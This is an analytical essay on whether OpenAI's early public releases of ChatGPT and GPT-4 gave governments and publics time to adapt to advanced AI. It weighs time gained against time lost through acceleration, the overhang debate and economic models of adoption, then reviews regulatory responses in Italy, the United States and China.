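# Whether early model releases helped governments and publics adapt to advanced AI

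## The claim that society needs time to adjust

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. The company defended these releases partly by arguing that people and governments need time to get used to advanced AI and should start while the systems can do little damage. Several governments began to act on AI in the following months, but it is much less clear whether the releases caused this and how much of it counts as adjustment.

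### The two models and the practice behind them

Both products rest on large language models, programs that learn from a lot of text to predict which word comes next. OpenAI built ChatGPT from a model in the GPT-3.5 series, which it had finished training in early 2022. According to the launch post (OpenAI, 2022), human trainers taught the model to converse by writing sample dialogues in which they played both the user and the assistant. The trainers then ranked alternative replies by quality, and OpenAI trained a scoring model on the rankings and tuned the chatbot to earn high scores. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free research preview and listed its faults, including plausible but wrong answers.

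OpenAI's own staff seem to have underestimated how quickly ChatGPT would gain users. Willison (2023) quoted a report that employees bet on how many users it would have in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but it passed a million in five days. Good Morning America's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI will reshape society, acknowledges risks* (2023) reports that it had 100 million monthly users within a few months, a number TikTok took nine months to reach.

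GPT-4 accepts images as well as text. OpenAI reported at launch that it scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom 10%. Outside researchers from Casetext, a legal technology firm, and Stanford's CodeX centre ran the exam. OpenAI spent six months making the model safer, had more than 50 outside experts test it adversarially, and reported that it complied with forbidden requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5. It still invented facts, and determined users could get around its limits. Access was narrower than for ChatGPT. Paying subscribers could use it up to a cap, developers had to join a waiting list, and only one partner could try image input.

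OpenAI uses the term "iterative deployment" for its practice of releasing gradually stronger models to the public so that the company and society can learn from each one. According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy lead, argued that the company had already worked this way before ChatGPT with GPT-2, a weaker model that it released in increments, sharing lessons at each step.

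Developers and society can both learn from early releases, but these are separate benefits, and OpenAI did not always claim both. The company discussed user feedback and safety lessons from earlier models in the "Iterative deployment" section of its ChatGPT launch post, but did not mention society adjusting there. It made that argument three months later.

### The argument of February 2023

*Planning for AGI and Beyond* set out OpenAI's approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems "generally smarter than humans". It argued for early release so that people could live with a series of systems, each somewhat stronger than the last, instead of having a very powerful one arrive suddenly. OpenAI expected powerful AI to make progress in the world much faster, and thought that people would cope better if this happened gradually.

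A gradual transition, on this account, gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening, experience the benefits and harms for themselves, adapt the economy, and put regulation in place. It also lets people work out together what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low". The argument depends heavily on those low stakes, because a mistake with a weak model does little harm and teaches something, while the same mistake with a very strong one may allow no second attempt. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted that some harm would come with the learning. When an interviewer asked whether the company would adapt its systems as negative things occurred, he replied "For sure", according to BYU's *AI Transcript (Condensed)*.

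Another argument for early release is that AI is hard to predict. OpenAI observed that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, which makes it hard to plan without experience of real use. If nobody can foresee how people will use a model, testing it for longer before release teaches developers less than one might hope. In April 2023, OpenAI conceded in *Our approach to AI safety* that extensive testing could not predict all the ways people would abuse its technology.

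Early release lets the public start adjusting sooner, but it gives them more time only if it doesn't also make dangerous systems arrive earlier. In the same February post, OpenAI wrote that slowing down at critical junctures might also be important "to give society enough time to adapt". It therefore presented both early release and slower development as ways to help society adapt, but didn't say when to choose one over the other.

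OpenAI wrote that the balance between the upsides and downsides of deployment could shift at some point, and that it would then significantly change its plans. Its examples of downsides were empowering malicious actors, creating social and economic disruptions, and accelerating an unsafe race. This is a real concession, because it identifies the kind of evidence that should count against the policy. But the company named no level of misuse, disruption or racing that would trigger the change, and no outside body to judge whether that level had been reached. *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a response on the blog Astral Codex Ten, complained that OpenAI was promising to do everything right only "at some indefinite point" when it decided that AI was a threat, but granted that there are real arguments for an AI company to move fast first and turn careful later.

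When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it had some evidence that the release might accelerate competition. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) discusses this risk and cites forecasters who predicted that delaying the release by another six months would reduce the acceleration. Because the forecast didn't estimate the size of the reduction, it cannot show that the downsides of release had come to outweigh the upsides. Still, OpenAI had considered waiting longer and had reason to think that going ahead would have a downside of the kind named in its own condition.

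Altman put the argument more vividly in public. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman frets over 'potentially scary' A.I. tools* (Mollman, 2023) collects tweets in which he wrote that current tools were not very scary, that potentially scary ones might not be far off, and that regulation "will take time to figure out". In the March interview that Good Morning America reported, he imagined OpenAI building a "GPT-7" in secret and releasing it all at once, which he thought would have far more downside. The best-known version is in Stanford eCorner's *Is Developing AI Worth the Money?* (2024), where he said that OpenAI would not be a very good neighbour if it built AGI "in a basement" while the world walked along blindfolded, and that leaders and institutions needed time to react. He acknowledged in the same talk that future developments might make iterative deployment a worse strategy.

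In 2023 TIME judged that the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 had proved this argument right, "at least so far". It said humanity had adapted quickly to the tools "without collapsing in on itself". Lawmakers had begun to discuss regulation seriously, the American and British governments had announced AI initiatives, and the G7 group of wealthy democracies had a plan to coordinate. People were gradually learning how to use the tools, and how not to.

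Society's survival so far is weak evidence that it can handle stronger systems. Altman's premise was that the stakes were still low, and if they were, society would have avoided collapse whether or not it adapted. The announcements are better evidence, but only of intentions. TIME itself noted that even the leading computer scientists did not know how to reliably constrain more powerful models. Altman sounded less certain in December 2025, when he said of giving people time to adapt that "you could imagine us getting that wrong", as Fortune (2025) reported.

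### Five things that "adaptation" can mean

One problem with TIME's verdict is that a worried public, a new law and a drop in fraud can all be called adaptation. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines the term more exactly, as adjusting society to reduce the expected harm from a given AI capability while holding fixed how far that capability has spread. The paper argues that a society needs shared awareness and understanding, as well as capable institutions, to put such adjustments into practice.

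One of the paper's examples is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a particular employee a deceptive message to get into a company's systems. AI can write these messages automatically. The example helps distinguish five parts of adaptation.

- Awareness: people know that the technology exists. An office worker has heard that a chatbot can write a convincing personal message.
- Understanding: people know enough about its powers and faults to act sensibly. The worker realises that fluent prose and a familiar tone are no longer signs of an honest sender.
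- Rules: developers or users face binding requirements. A legislature makes it a crime to use AI to impersonate someone for gain.
- Capacity: institutions have the staff, money, skill and access to do their work. A police unit can trace the messages and build a case.
- Protection: less harm reaches people. Fewer criminals get in, and those who do find little, because the company lets only a few employees open its sensitive files.

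A society can have any of the first four and lack the fifth. It can also have rules without capacity. By Bernardi and colleagues' account, in May 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body for testing advanced models, had still not received frontier models before their release. (A frontier model is a general AI model about as capable as the strongest in existence at the time.)

A society needs more than time to move from the top of the list to the bottom. Bernardi and colleagues point out that British pedestrian deaths fell partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns, and that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. A gradual transition gives people an opportunity to adapt, but they may not use it.

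Their definition also brings out a complication for OpenAI's argument. It holds the spread of a capability fixed, but a public release changes the spread. For a harm such as phishing one can write, roughly:

expected harm = number of attempts × share of attempts that succeed × damage per success

Bernardi and colleagues sort adaptive measures by when they act. Avoidance, such as a credible threat of punishment, reduces the number of attempts. Defence, such as staff training, reduces the share that succeed, and remedies limit the damage afterwards. A model release may instead increase the number of attempts. Suppose a new model tripled the number of attempts, and the alarm led companies to halve the success rate. Harm would rise by half, even though companies had adapted. The adaptation might still be worthwhile if criminals were going to get such a model soon anyway, or if the same defences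 held against a much stronger one, but that needs a separate argument.

Bernardi and colleagues recommend that companies use staged release, in which a developer widens access to a system step by step, to give society more time to adjust. This gives OpenAI's general idea some outside support. GPT-4's release came fairly close to this approach, since it had a usage cap and a waiting list. ChatGPT's release was much less gradual. OpenAI offered it free to the public from the first day, and the number of users grew faster than anyone in the betting pool had guessed.

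### Why the order of events does not establish cause

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and a burst of government activity followed. The timing alone is not enough to credit the releases, because the same sequence would appear if legislators were continuing with bills already in progress, or if technical progress across the field had both drawn officials' attention and made the products possible. If a rival was about to launch a comparable chatbot anyway, OpenAI's decision may have brought the response forward by some months and changed little else.

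To claim that the releases caused an improvement is to claim something about a counterfactual, that is, about what would have happened had OpenAI released the models later or not at all. Take any one of the five parts, for instance the number of government staff who can test an advanced model. Then:

effect of the release = level reached with the release − level the world would have reached by the same date without it

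Researchers can in principle measure how far governments and publics had adapted by 2023, but they cannot observe how far adaptation would have gone by then without the release. A simple comparison of 2023 with 2022 uses the 2022 level as an estimate of the latter, which is accurate only if nothing would have changed over the year without the release. That is a strong assumption in a field moving as quickly as AI.

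The answer also depends on what early release is compared with. Altman compares it with building GPT-7 secretly in a basement and then shocking the world with it, and almost any gradual policy looks good beside that. The forecasters who considered GPT-4 compared its release with a much milder alternative, releasing the same model six months later. OpenAI could also have given governments and researchers early access while holding back the public product, or launched more quietly. Early release might be better than secrecy followed by a shock but worse than a six-month delay, so a defence against the first alternative is not a defence against the second.

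In April 2023, OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* that iterative deployment had brought various stakeholders into the conversation more effectively than if they had lacked firsthand experience of the tools. This is plausible, since an official who has used a chatbot probably takes a briefing on AI more seriously than one who has only read about it. But OpenAI offered no comparison with people who lacked that experience, and it claimed only that stakeholders had joined a conversation, not that this had produced a working regulator or reduced harm.

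Other evidence can narrow the uncertainty, including what officials had planned before November 2022, what reasons they gave when they acted, and what happened with technologies that had no comparable launch. This evidence will probably support firmer conclusions about some parts of adaptation than about others. A jump in public awareness within weeks of a launch is easier to attribute to the launch than a fall in fraud losses three years later, which could have many other causes.

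## Theory: when early release gains time and when it loses time

Some simple arithmetic shows how much time society gains or loses from early release if powerful AI also arrives sooner as a result.

### Preparation time

Preparation time is the period between the date when society starts to take advanced AI seriously and the date when powerful AI arrives:

preparation time = date powerful AI arrives − date society takes notice

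If early release gives society notice of advanced AI *a* years sooner but also makes it arrive *r* years sooner, society gains *a* − *r* years to prepare. If *r* is larger than *a*, society loses time.

For example, suppose that without early release people would take notice in year 12 and powerful AI would arrive in year 15, leaving 3 years to adapt. With early release, people take notice in year 8 and powerful AI arrives in year 13, leaving 5 years. Here *a* is 4 and *r* is 2, so the gain is 2 years.

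This treats every year as equally useful, which is doubtful. A fairly modest drop in the share of time used well is enough to cancel the two-year gain. If society would have used half of the 3 years well, it would have had 1.5 useful years, and it gets the same 1.5 if it uses only 30% of the 5 years well. The share could fall because getting used to weak systems makes people complacent, or because legislators spend the extra years writing rules for faults that stronger systems won't have. It could also rise, since officials who have used the tools for years probably understand them better. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

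Whether early release gains time also depends on how people respond to it. Visible progress makes them more afraid of an AI disaster, but also more afraid that a rival company or country will get the technology first. A government that fears disaster may pay for safety testing, while one that fears falling behind may subsidise its own developers. Those subsidies bring powerful AI closer and so use up some of the time that early notice was supposed to provide.

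Many technical safety researchers, who work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend, took advanced AI seriously long before ChatGPT, so early release doesn't move their starting date. They lose *r* years (2 in the example) whatever the rest of society does. Released models might make their remaining years more productive, but this has to be weighed against a definite loss.

### Computing power or new insights

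The size of *r* depends largely on what limits AI progress. Users of the online forum LessWrong argued about this under a post by the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023). Critch thought that OpenAI had on balance reduced the risk of human extinction from AI, mainly because its products were useful and fallible enough for the public to discuss AI in concrete terms.

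One commenter disagreed and proposed two toy models, while stressing that neither is correct. In one, only computing power matters, so AGI arrives as soon as computation becomes cheap enough, and OpenAI cannot change that date. Its work only produces systems such as GPT-3 and GPT-4 sooner, which spreads the same total progress over more visible steps and gives researchers something to study. In this model *r* is zero and society gains all of *a*.

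Now suppose that progress depends entirely on new insights and the price of computing power is irrelevant. Large language models are one of a series of steps that developers must take to reach AGI. A company that takes this step early brings AGI closer, both by completing the step and by showing other developers that the approach works. Here *r* may be as large as *a*, or larger if the success attracts many imitators. The commenter thought this model was closer to reality and provisionally concluded that OpenAI had done much more harm than good.

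The two models help clarify the disagreement, but they don't distinguish building an AI system from releasing it. If insights are the bottleneck, OpenAI's research would have advanced the field to some extent even if the company had kept it private, since staff could take the ideas elsewhere. Release adds customers, revenue and attention from rivals. The commenter's argument is therefore mostly against OpenAI's research programme and only partly against its decision to release the results.

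In the discussion under Critch's post, one participant guessed that Google and other rivals were probably only about six months from releasing similar products. If so, holding back ChatGPT would have changed both *a* and *r* by around half a year at most, unless the pace of the releases also mattered. The participant thought it might have, because ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and GPT-4 came out in quick succession, and a slower sequence might have let the public get used to each step without alarm. In that case, early release could have brought notice forward by more than six months.

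The toy models came with a guess that somebody would have developed a system like ChatGPT 3 to 7 years later if OpenAI had not scaled up GPT-2 and invested in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the tuning on human rankings that it used for ChatGPT. The number was "just my eyeballing" and came with a request for better ones. It is far larger than the six-month guess because it covers years of research as well as the launch. The two guesses could both be right, in which case OpenAI's existence greatly accelerated AI while the release of ChatGPT did so only slightly.

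Another participant questioned whether safety researchers had lost anything. Older safety work often assumed that an advanced AI would operate more like a conventional computer program than like a human mind, and language models cast doubt on that. If most research done before language models was going to be a dead end, researchers could not make real progress until the models existed, so getting the models earlier also let researchers start earlier. But this again supports building the models more than it supports launching ChatGPT. As someone else pointed out, OpenAI had already made earlier GPT models available, and safety researchers were doing good work on them before most people had heard of the technology.

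The reply to this objection accepted part of it and reframed the question as one about the gap between language models and AGI. Suppose that language models always come a fixed number of years before AGI, because a useful and impressive language model draws money and talent into building AGI. Then producing one earlier moves both dates by the same amount, *a* equals *r*, and society gains nothing. The reply described this as roughly right. On this view, an impressive product causes both the alarm and the acceleration.

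Others in the discussion doubted that a release could raise public concern without also attracting hype and funding, since the hype was a large part of what worried people. This seems correct for a mass-market launch. It is less clear for a private demonstration to officials and researchers, which would produce a smaller *a* but probably also a much smaller *r*.

### The overhang argument

Defenders of early release can reply that the hype and funding were coming anyway. They can also argue that holding back now leaves an overhang of unused potential, such as spare computing power or unreleased capability, which could later produce a sudden jump. On this view, delay pushes progress into a later and more dangerous period, so it saves less time than it appears to.

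Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, made an influential version of this argument in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), though he was defending the research, not the launch of ChatGPT. Critics said that RLHF hastened dangerous systems by making AI more profitable. Christiano answered that without it people would underestimate AI for longer, and progress would then be faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake. Similarly, he would much prefer training runs for transformative AI to cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because developers who have been spending little can increase their spending very quickly.

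The argument also relies on a view about when safety work is useful. Christiano expected the great majority of effective work to happen once researchers had systems close to posing a serious risk, since only then could they study the relevant failures directly. He therefore values slower progress at that stage more than slower progress now. Someone who thinks early theoretical work matters as much has less reason to accept faster progress now in exchange for slower progress later.

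Oliver Habryka, who helps to run LessWrong, replied that Christiano had underestimated the commercial effect. He guessed that ChatGPT alone, by setting off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation, had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano responded that ChatGPT had such an impact because people's impression of language models lagged far behind what the models could do. He expected that gap to close anyway, probably by the time GPT-4 came out. But he said it was reasonable to consider the release "a really destructive decision".

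Their disagreement narrowed as the exchange went on. Habryka explained that he was counting total AI investment of perhaps $200 billion to $500 billion a year, of which $10 billion is 2–5%. Christiano did not dispute this, and estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by 1 to 4 weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the $10 billion went more directly towards AGI than most AI investment and saw some chance that the release had changed the race dramatically. He also worried that regulation would be harder with Google and Microsoft both racing.

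These guesses allow a rough calculation for ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have alerted people anyway, releasing ChatGPT first alerted them about 15 weeks sooner, the time between the two launches. Subtracting Christiano's *r* leaves a gain of 11 to 14 weeks. Subtracting Habryka's leaves anything from a gain of 7 weeks to a loss of 1. I would not put much weight on the exact numbers, because all the inputs are guesses from early 2023 and the calculation assumes that OpenAI would have released GPT-4 on the same date. But by either estimate, the launch of ChatGPT by itself changed preparation time by a few months at most. How well society uses its years of preparation could easily matter more.

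In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, the AI safety company Conjecture argued against the overhang argument, saying that there is no clear line between using up an overhang and discovering new capabilities. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets a model to write out its reasoning step by step. Conjecture claimed that a small group of hobbyists knew the technique for years before it became widely known, and that developers then began to train models to reason this way, so using up the overhang led to further progress. Christiano doubted this history. He thought the technique caught on quickly once models were good enough to benefit from it, and that any delay had almost no effect.

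In Christiano's numerical example, making AI look a year more advanced today might bring the final date forward by only half a year, because other inputs, such as growth in computing power and the training of new researchers, still take time. Society loses a year now and gets half a year back later, which breaks even if later years are twice as valuable. He did not claim a net gain. He thought faster progress had probably switched from helpful to harmful around the time of GPT-3, in 2020, though he could imagine changing his mind with hindsight.

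The overhang argument therefore supports early release less strongly than it first appears to. It lowers the estimated harm from acceleration but doesn't show that there is none. Using up an overhang is clearly good only if somebody would almost certainly have used it up anyway and if doing so earlier does not lead to further progress. The first condition looks plausible for ChatGPT, since its rivals seem to have been close behind. The second is much more doubtful, and measurements suggest that AI investment and competition increased after the launch.

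### Economic models of adoption and release

Economists have studied related questions with formal models. Most of these models concern adoption, meaning how widely people use a technology, and solve for what a planner who cares about society as a whole would choose. Their conclusions differ sharply, mainly because they rest on different assumptions about how people learn that a technology is harmful.

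*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) argues for caution. In its model, a new technology raises productivity in many sectors but may turn out to be dangerous, and society learns over time whether it is. The best adoption path is gradual and typically convex, starting slowly and speeding up as people become more confident that the technology is safe. If potential damages are large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress should lead to *slower* adoption. Faster progress increases both the benefits lost by waiting and the damage a mistake would cause, and when potential damages are large enough, the second effect is bigger.

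This argument depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that damage rises with productivity, which Acemoglu and Lensman defend by arguing that more capable systems would make both misuse and existential risks worse. The second is that society learns about the danger simply by waiting. Early use then adds no information, and it may be hard to undo if the danger turns out to be serious.

Joshua Gans changes the assumption about learning. In Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, a planner chooses how much AI to adopt in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the probability that the planner finds out during the first period equals the level of adoption, *x*. With no adoption the planner learns nothing, and with full adoption the planner learns the truth. If the planner initially puts probability μ on harm and sees no sign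 of it, the probability falls to

μ(1 − *x*) / [μ(1 − *x*) + (1 − μ)]

Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period and that the harm, if real, is 3 per period. The planner puts a 35% probability on harm and does not discount the future. One period of full adoption then has an expected value of 1 − 0.35 × 3 = −0.05, so a planner who could not learn more about the harm would not adopt AI.

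But full adoption also reveals whether AI is harmful. With probability 65% it is safe, and the planner gains 1 in the second period. Otherwise the planner withdraws it and loses nothing more. The expected total is −0.05 + 0.65 = 0.60, so rapid adoption is worthwhile despite a small expected loss at the start.

The answer changes if the planner cannot withdraw the technology. A harmful AI then stays in use in the second period at a net loss of 2, and the total falls to −0.05 + 0.65 − 0.35 × 2 = −0.10. Adopting at half scale does better, with a total of about +0.10. It gives an even chance of detecting the harm while society is committed to only half of it. Gans compares adoption in the first period with what the planner would do if learning were impossible:

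| How the planner learns | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| From real use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, and possibly faster for a pessimist |
| From laboratory study over time | No change | Slower for an optimist, and no change for a pessimist |

An optimist here is a planner who would adopt AI on present information, and a pessimist is one who would not.

Gans gives good reasons to think that some harms only show up in real use. Laboratory tests work well for things like drugs and building materials, where the same process operates inside and outside the laboratory, but less well when the outcome depends on how millions of people change their behaviour. For instance, generative AI might demotivate students by making assessment harder, but might also give them new ways to learn in the longer run, which a short trial could miss. OpenAI makes a similar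 argument when it claims that it cannot foresee how people will use its models.

ChatGPT may not fit the reversible case. OpenAI runs the chatbot on its own computers and can change or withdraw it, but doing so would not erase the knowledge that such a product attracts a huge number of users, or undo the investments that rivals made in response. Gans's model also has no race, and adopting today's AI in it does not bring a more dangerous AI closer, so in effect he sets *r* to zero. His planner reacts to bad news at once, while a real government may need years to pass a law and hire people to enforce it.

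His results therefore support learning from use, but not necessarily a launch as large as ChatGPT's. Gans's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024) recommends more small-scale experiments to find harms while the damage can still be limited. He also notes that preparing for harm can partly replace learning about it. When adoption is reversible and learning comes from use, measures that make harm less severe also make discovering it early less valuable. A government that already has strong defences therefore gains less from an early release.

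Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine learning from use with learning from the passage of time. In their model, a company decides how quickly to scale up a technology, and it may ignore some of the harm to others or capture an unusually large share of the gains. They show that the regulator's best safeguard against not knowing what the company knows or wants is an adaptive speed limit. This caps how far the company may scale up the technology in each period, and the regulator adjusts the cap as evidence comes in. The result depends on scaling being irreversible. If the company could always scale back, there would be much less reason to limit each increase.

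Their extension to "mitigating" measures comes closest to OpenAI's argument about adaptation. In it, a dangerous technology can become safe over time as institutions and technical defences develop, but they assume that this happens no faster, and perhaps more slowly, at a larger scale. Waiting then helps society to prepare as well as to learn. This supports gradual deployment, but within a limit that someone other than the developer sets. Koh and Sanguanmoo also judge that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments seems premature in hindsight, since more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from scaling. That is some evidence in favour of having continued, but weaker evidence that each step was a good bet when the developers took it, because a risky choice can turn out well.

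Unlike the models above, *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) includes competition between companies over when to release. The paper is a preliminary draft and has not been peer reviewed. In its model, two companies develop similar AI systems, which get better and safer the longer they work on them, and whichever company releases first gets a larger market share. Both would like to wait, but neither can trust the other to do so, so they release earlier than would be best for society.

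In Qi's illustrative equations, a fairly small advantage from being first can cut development time by more than two thirds. The example assumes that each year of work closes about 63% of the remaining gap to a perfect model, that companies discount future profits at 10% a year, and that the first to release gets 60% of the market. A company without a rival would then wait about 2.4 years and release a model at 91% of the maximum quality. With a rival, it would release after about 0.7 years, at 51%.

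Qi also finds that a compulsory waiting period makes things worse, but this result depends on the unusual assumption that companies must stop improving a system once they announce that it is ready. They therefore announce earlier and release a worse system on the same date. The result would not apply to a delay during which the developer continued to test and improve the system, as OpenAI did for six months before releasing GPT-4. A minimum quality standard performs much better in Qi's model if regulators can define and measure quality, which is difficult in practice.

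Qi's conclusion that companies release too early also follows partly from what his theoretical model leaves out. In it, society doesn't learn from a release or prepare faster because of one, so no benefit offsets the harm. Qi also assumes that harm always falls as an AI model improves, whereas Acemoglu and Lensman assume that it rises with productivity. Both assumptions can be right about different harms. Another six months of work on GPT-4 might have made it less likely to invent facts, but a more capable model could also be more useful to a criminal. Extra development time is a good remedy for the first problem, but for the second it matters much more whether people outside the company use that time to prepare.

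## What governments did in 2023 and 2024, and what prompted it

Public records show part of what governments did after the models were released. They also help to establish why, because they can show whether a measure was under way before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, whether its text names frontier models or generative models (which produce text, images or sound), and why the officials involved said they acted. This evidence suggests causes but does not prove them. ChatGPT may have changed a measure that officials had already begun, and officials like to be seen both responding to voters' worries and having acted before anyone else.

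### Policy begun before ChatGPT

Governments were already paying more attention to AI each year. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) found that the number of laws mentioning AI passed across the 127 countries it examined rose from 1 in 2016 to 37 in 2022.

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021. Its draft sorted AI by purpose, banning a few uses outright and putting duties on "high-risk" ones such as hiring. It had no rules for models without a fixed purpose. In 2022, national governments drafted their own version, known as the Council text, which would have applied some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems once the Commission had worked out how. Ministers adopted it on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's launch, but negotiators had settled it in November. OpenAI had already sent EU officials a paper in September 2022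 arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, TIME reported in June 2023.

China issued its deep synthesis rules on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT launched. They cover software that generates or alters text, images, sound and video, including chatbots. Providers must verify their users' identities and label content that could mislead the public.

Three American measures were issued or already drafted before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they cannot have been responses to it. In October 2022, the White House published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which has no legal force and contains five principles, among them protection from discrimination by algorithms. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, released a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in January 2023, but Congress had ordered it two years earlier and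 NIST had already published two drafts. The strictest American measure was a set of export controls in October 2022, which restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them, partly because of AI's military uses.

Still, no government had a body for testing frontier models, and no rule applied to a model because of the computing power used to train it. The technology writer Azeem Azhar wrote in *You say you want AI revolution?*, a column from the week of the Bletchley summit, that governments were already moving in late 2022, but slowly, and that ChatGPT "woke everyone up". This is one observer's impression, though the dates of the later measures fit it fairly well.

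### Italy's temporary ban

Italy acted first, and its measure has the clearest connection to the release of ChatGPT. On 30 March 2023 its data protection regulator, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Ten days earlier, ChatGPT had leaked users' conversations and subscribers' payment details, according to the Italian news agency AGI in *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). WilmerHale's *Italy's Privacy Regulator Takes Action Against ChatGPT* (2023) lists the regulator's other concerns, including unlawful use of personal data and the lack of any system to keep children out. OpenAI had 20 days to explain how it would comply and blocked access from Italy in the meantime, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

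The regulator soon offered terms. The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, in *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), set out nine measures and promised to suspend the ban once OpenAI had carried out seven of them, with a deadline of 30 April. OpenAI had to:

- publish a notice explaining how it used personal data to train its models, including data about people who had never used ChatGPT, and show it to users before they registered;
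- let people in Italy object to this use, and have false statements about them corrected or erased;
- stop relying on its contract with users as the legal ground for training on their data, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead;
- ask users their age and turn away those who said they were minors.

The other two measures, which had later deadlines, required OpenAI to submit a plan for checking users' ages properly and to run a campaign in the Italian media telling people that it had probably collected their data. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April.

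The release clearly caused this measure, since without a product in wide use there would have been no leak and no Italian users to protect. The leak is also a fair example of learning from use, because OpenAI had not found the fault beforehand. But the Garante was enforcing a 2016 European privacy law with powers and staff it already had. The episode shows that an existing institution could respond within days to a harm it already understood, but it is much weaker evidence about harms for which no institution was responsible.

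### From the Senate hearing to Executive Order 14110

In the United States, public worry about ChatGPT began in schools. Fortune (2023) reported that a panic over cheating had grown into concern about falsehoods, copyright and jobs, and that this concern had brought Altman and other chief executives to the White House in early May.

On 16 May a Senate subcommittee questioned Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM and the psychologist Gary Marcus. Richard Blumenthal, the chair, opened by playing a recording of ChatGPT-written remarks in an imitation of his own voice, made by voice-cloning software trained on his speeches. The transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), contains unusually direct evidence of the senators' motives. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, said that a year earlier "we couldn't have had this hearing" because the technology had not entered public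 consciousness. Blumenthal also argued that Congress had failed to act on social media in time and should not repeat the mistake.

Blumenthal proposed that companies should have to test their systems, disclose known risks and admit independent researchers. Some senators also discussed creating a national AI regulator, which Altman supported, according to Akin Gump's *Senate Judiciary OpenAI Hearing* (2023). These proposals were not binding, and Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, remarked that the Senate was designed to slow things down. In September Blumenthal and Hawley published an outline for a law, which Congress did not pass. Blumenthal declared that month that "there will be regulation", according to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*.

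The White House could seek promises from companies without Congress, and on 21 July 2023 seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to test new models for dangerous abilities before release, guard them against theft, share information about risks, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. The text mainly covered generative models more powerful than any then available. It named GPT-4 as one of the current models. The commitments were voluntary and carried no penalties.

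President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October. Its most novel rule applied to models above a compute threshold, a set amount of training computation. Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government about the training, the protections against theft and the results of safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. GPT-4 had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by outside estimates, so the general rule was aimed at its successors. The order also included instructions on military AI, privacy, education and telecommunications, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2024* (2024).

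The evidence on what prompted the order is mixed. *Biden Issues Executive Order on AI Safety* (Klare, 2023) presented it as a response to public anxiety following the release of ChatGPT and similar programs. Biden stressed speed, saying that AI was driving change at "warp speed" (PBS, *Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development*, 2023), and the headline of *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) quotes the remark "We can't move at a normal government pace". But at the signing, Vice President Kamala Harris said that their work had begun before generative AI captured global attention (Biden, *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order*, 2023). The Blueprint, which the order drew on along with NIST's framework, supports her account. The order also directed NIST to write a supplement on generative AI.

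Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, gave the most specific account, in an Associated Press interview that the radio station WFMK relayed. AI-generated pictures of Biden and his dog had alarmed him, as had what he heard about voice cloning, and a *Mission: Impossible* film released in July added to his worries. ChatGPT does not appear in this account. Public image generators, including OpenAI's own DALL·E 2, were available before ChatGPT, so fake pictures could have alarmed a president even if OpenAI had kept its chatbot private. It is harder to say whether he would have seen those pictures, or asked his staff about them, without the public excitement over ChatGPT.

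### China and the G7

OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, but Chinese companies hurried to produce their own chatbots, and Baidu presented one in March 2023. China's internet regulator published draft rules on generative AI on 11 April and a final version in July, which took effect on 15 August. Companies offering such services to the public must use lawfully obtained training data, label generated content and keep output in line with "core socialist values". A service that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The final version exempts research that a company does not offer to the public, and softens the draft's requirement that all output be true and accurate.

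These interim measures refer to the deep synthesis rules and extend them. Chinese regulators had already covered text generation before ChatGPT, so they would probably have produced something similar eventually. ChatGPT and its local imitations seem to have sped them up, since the draft appeared less than a month after Baidu launched its chatbot.

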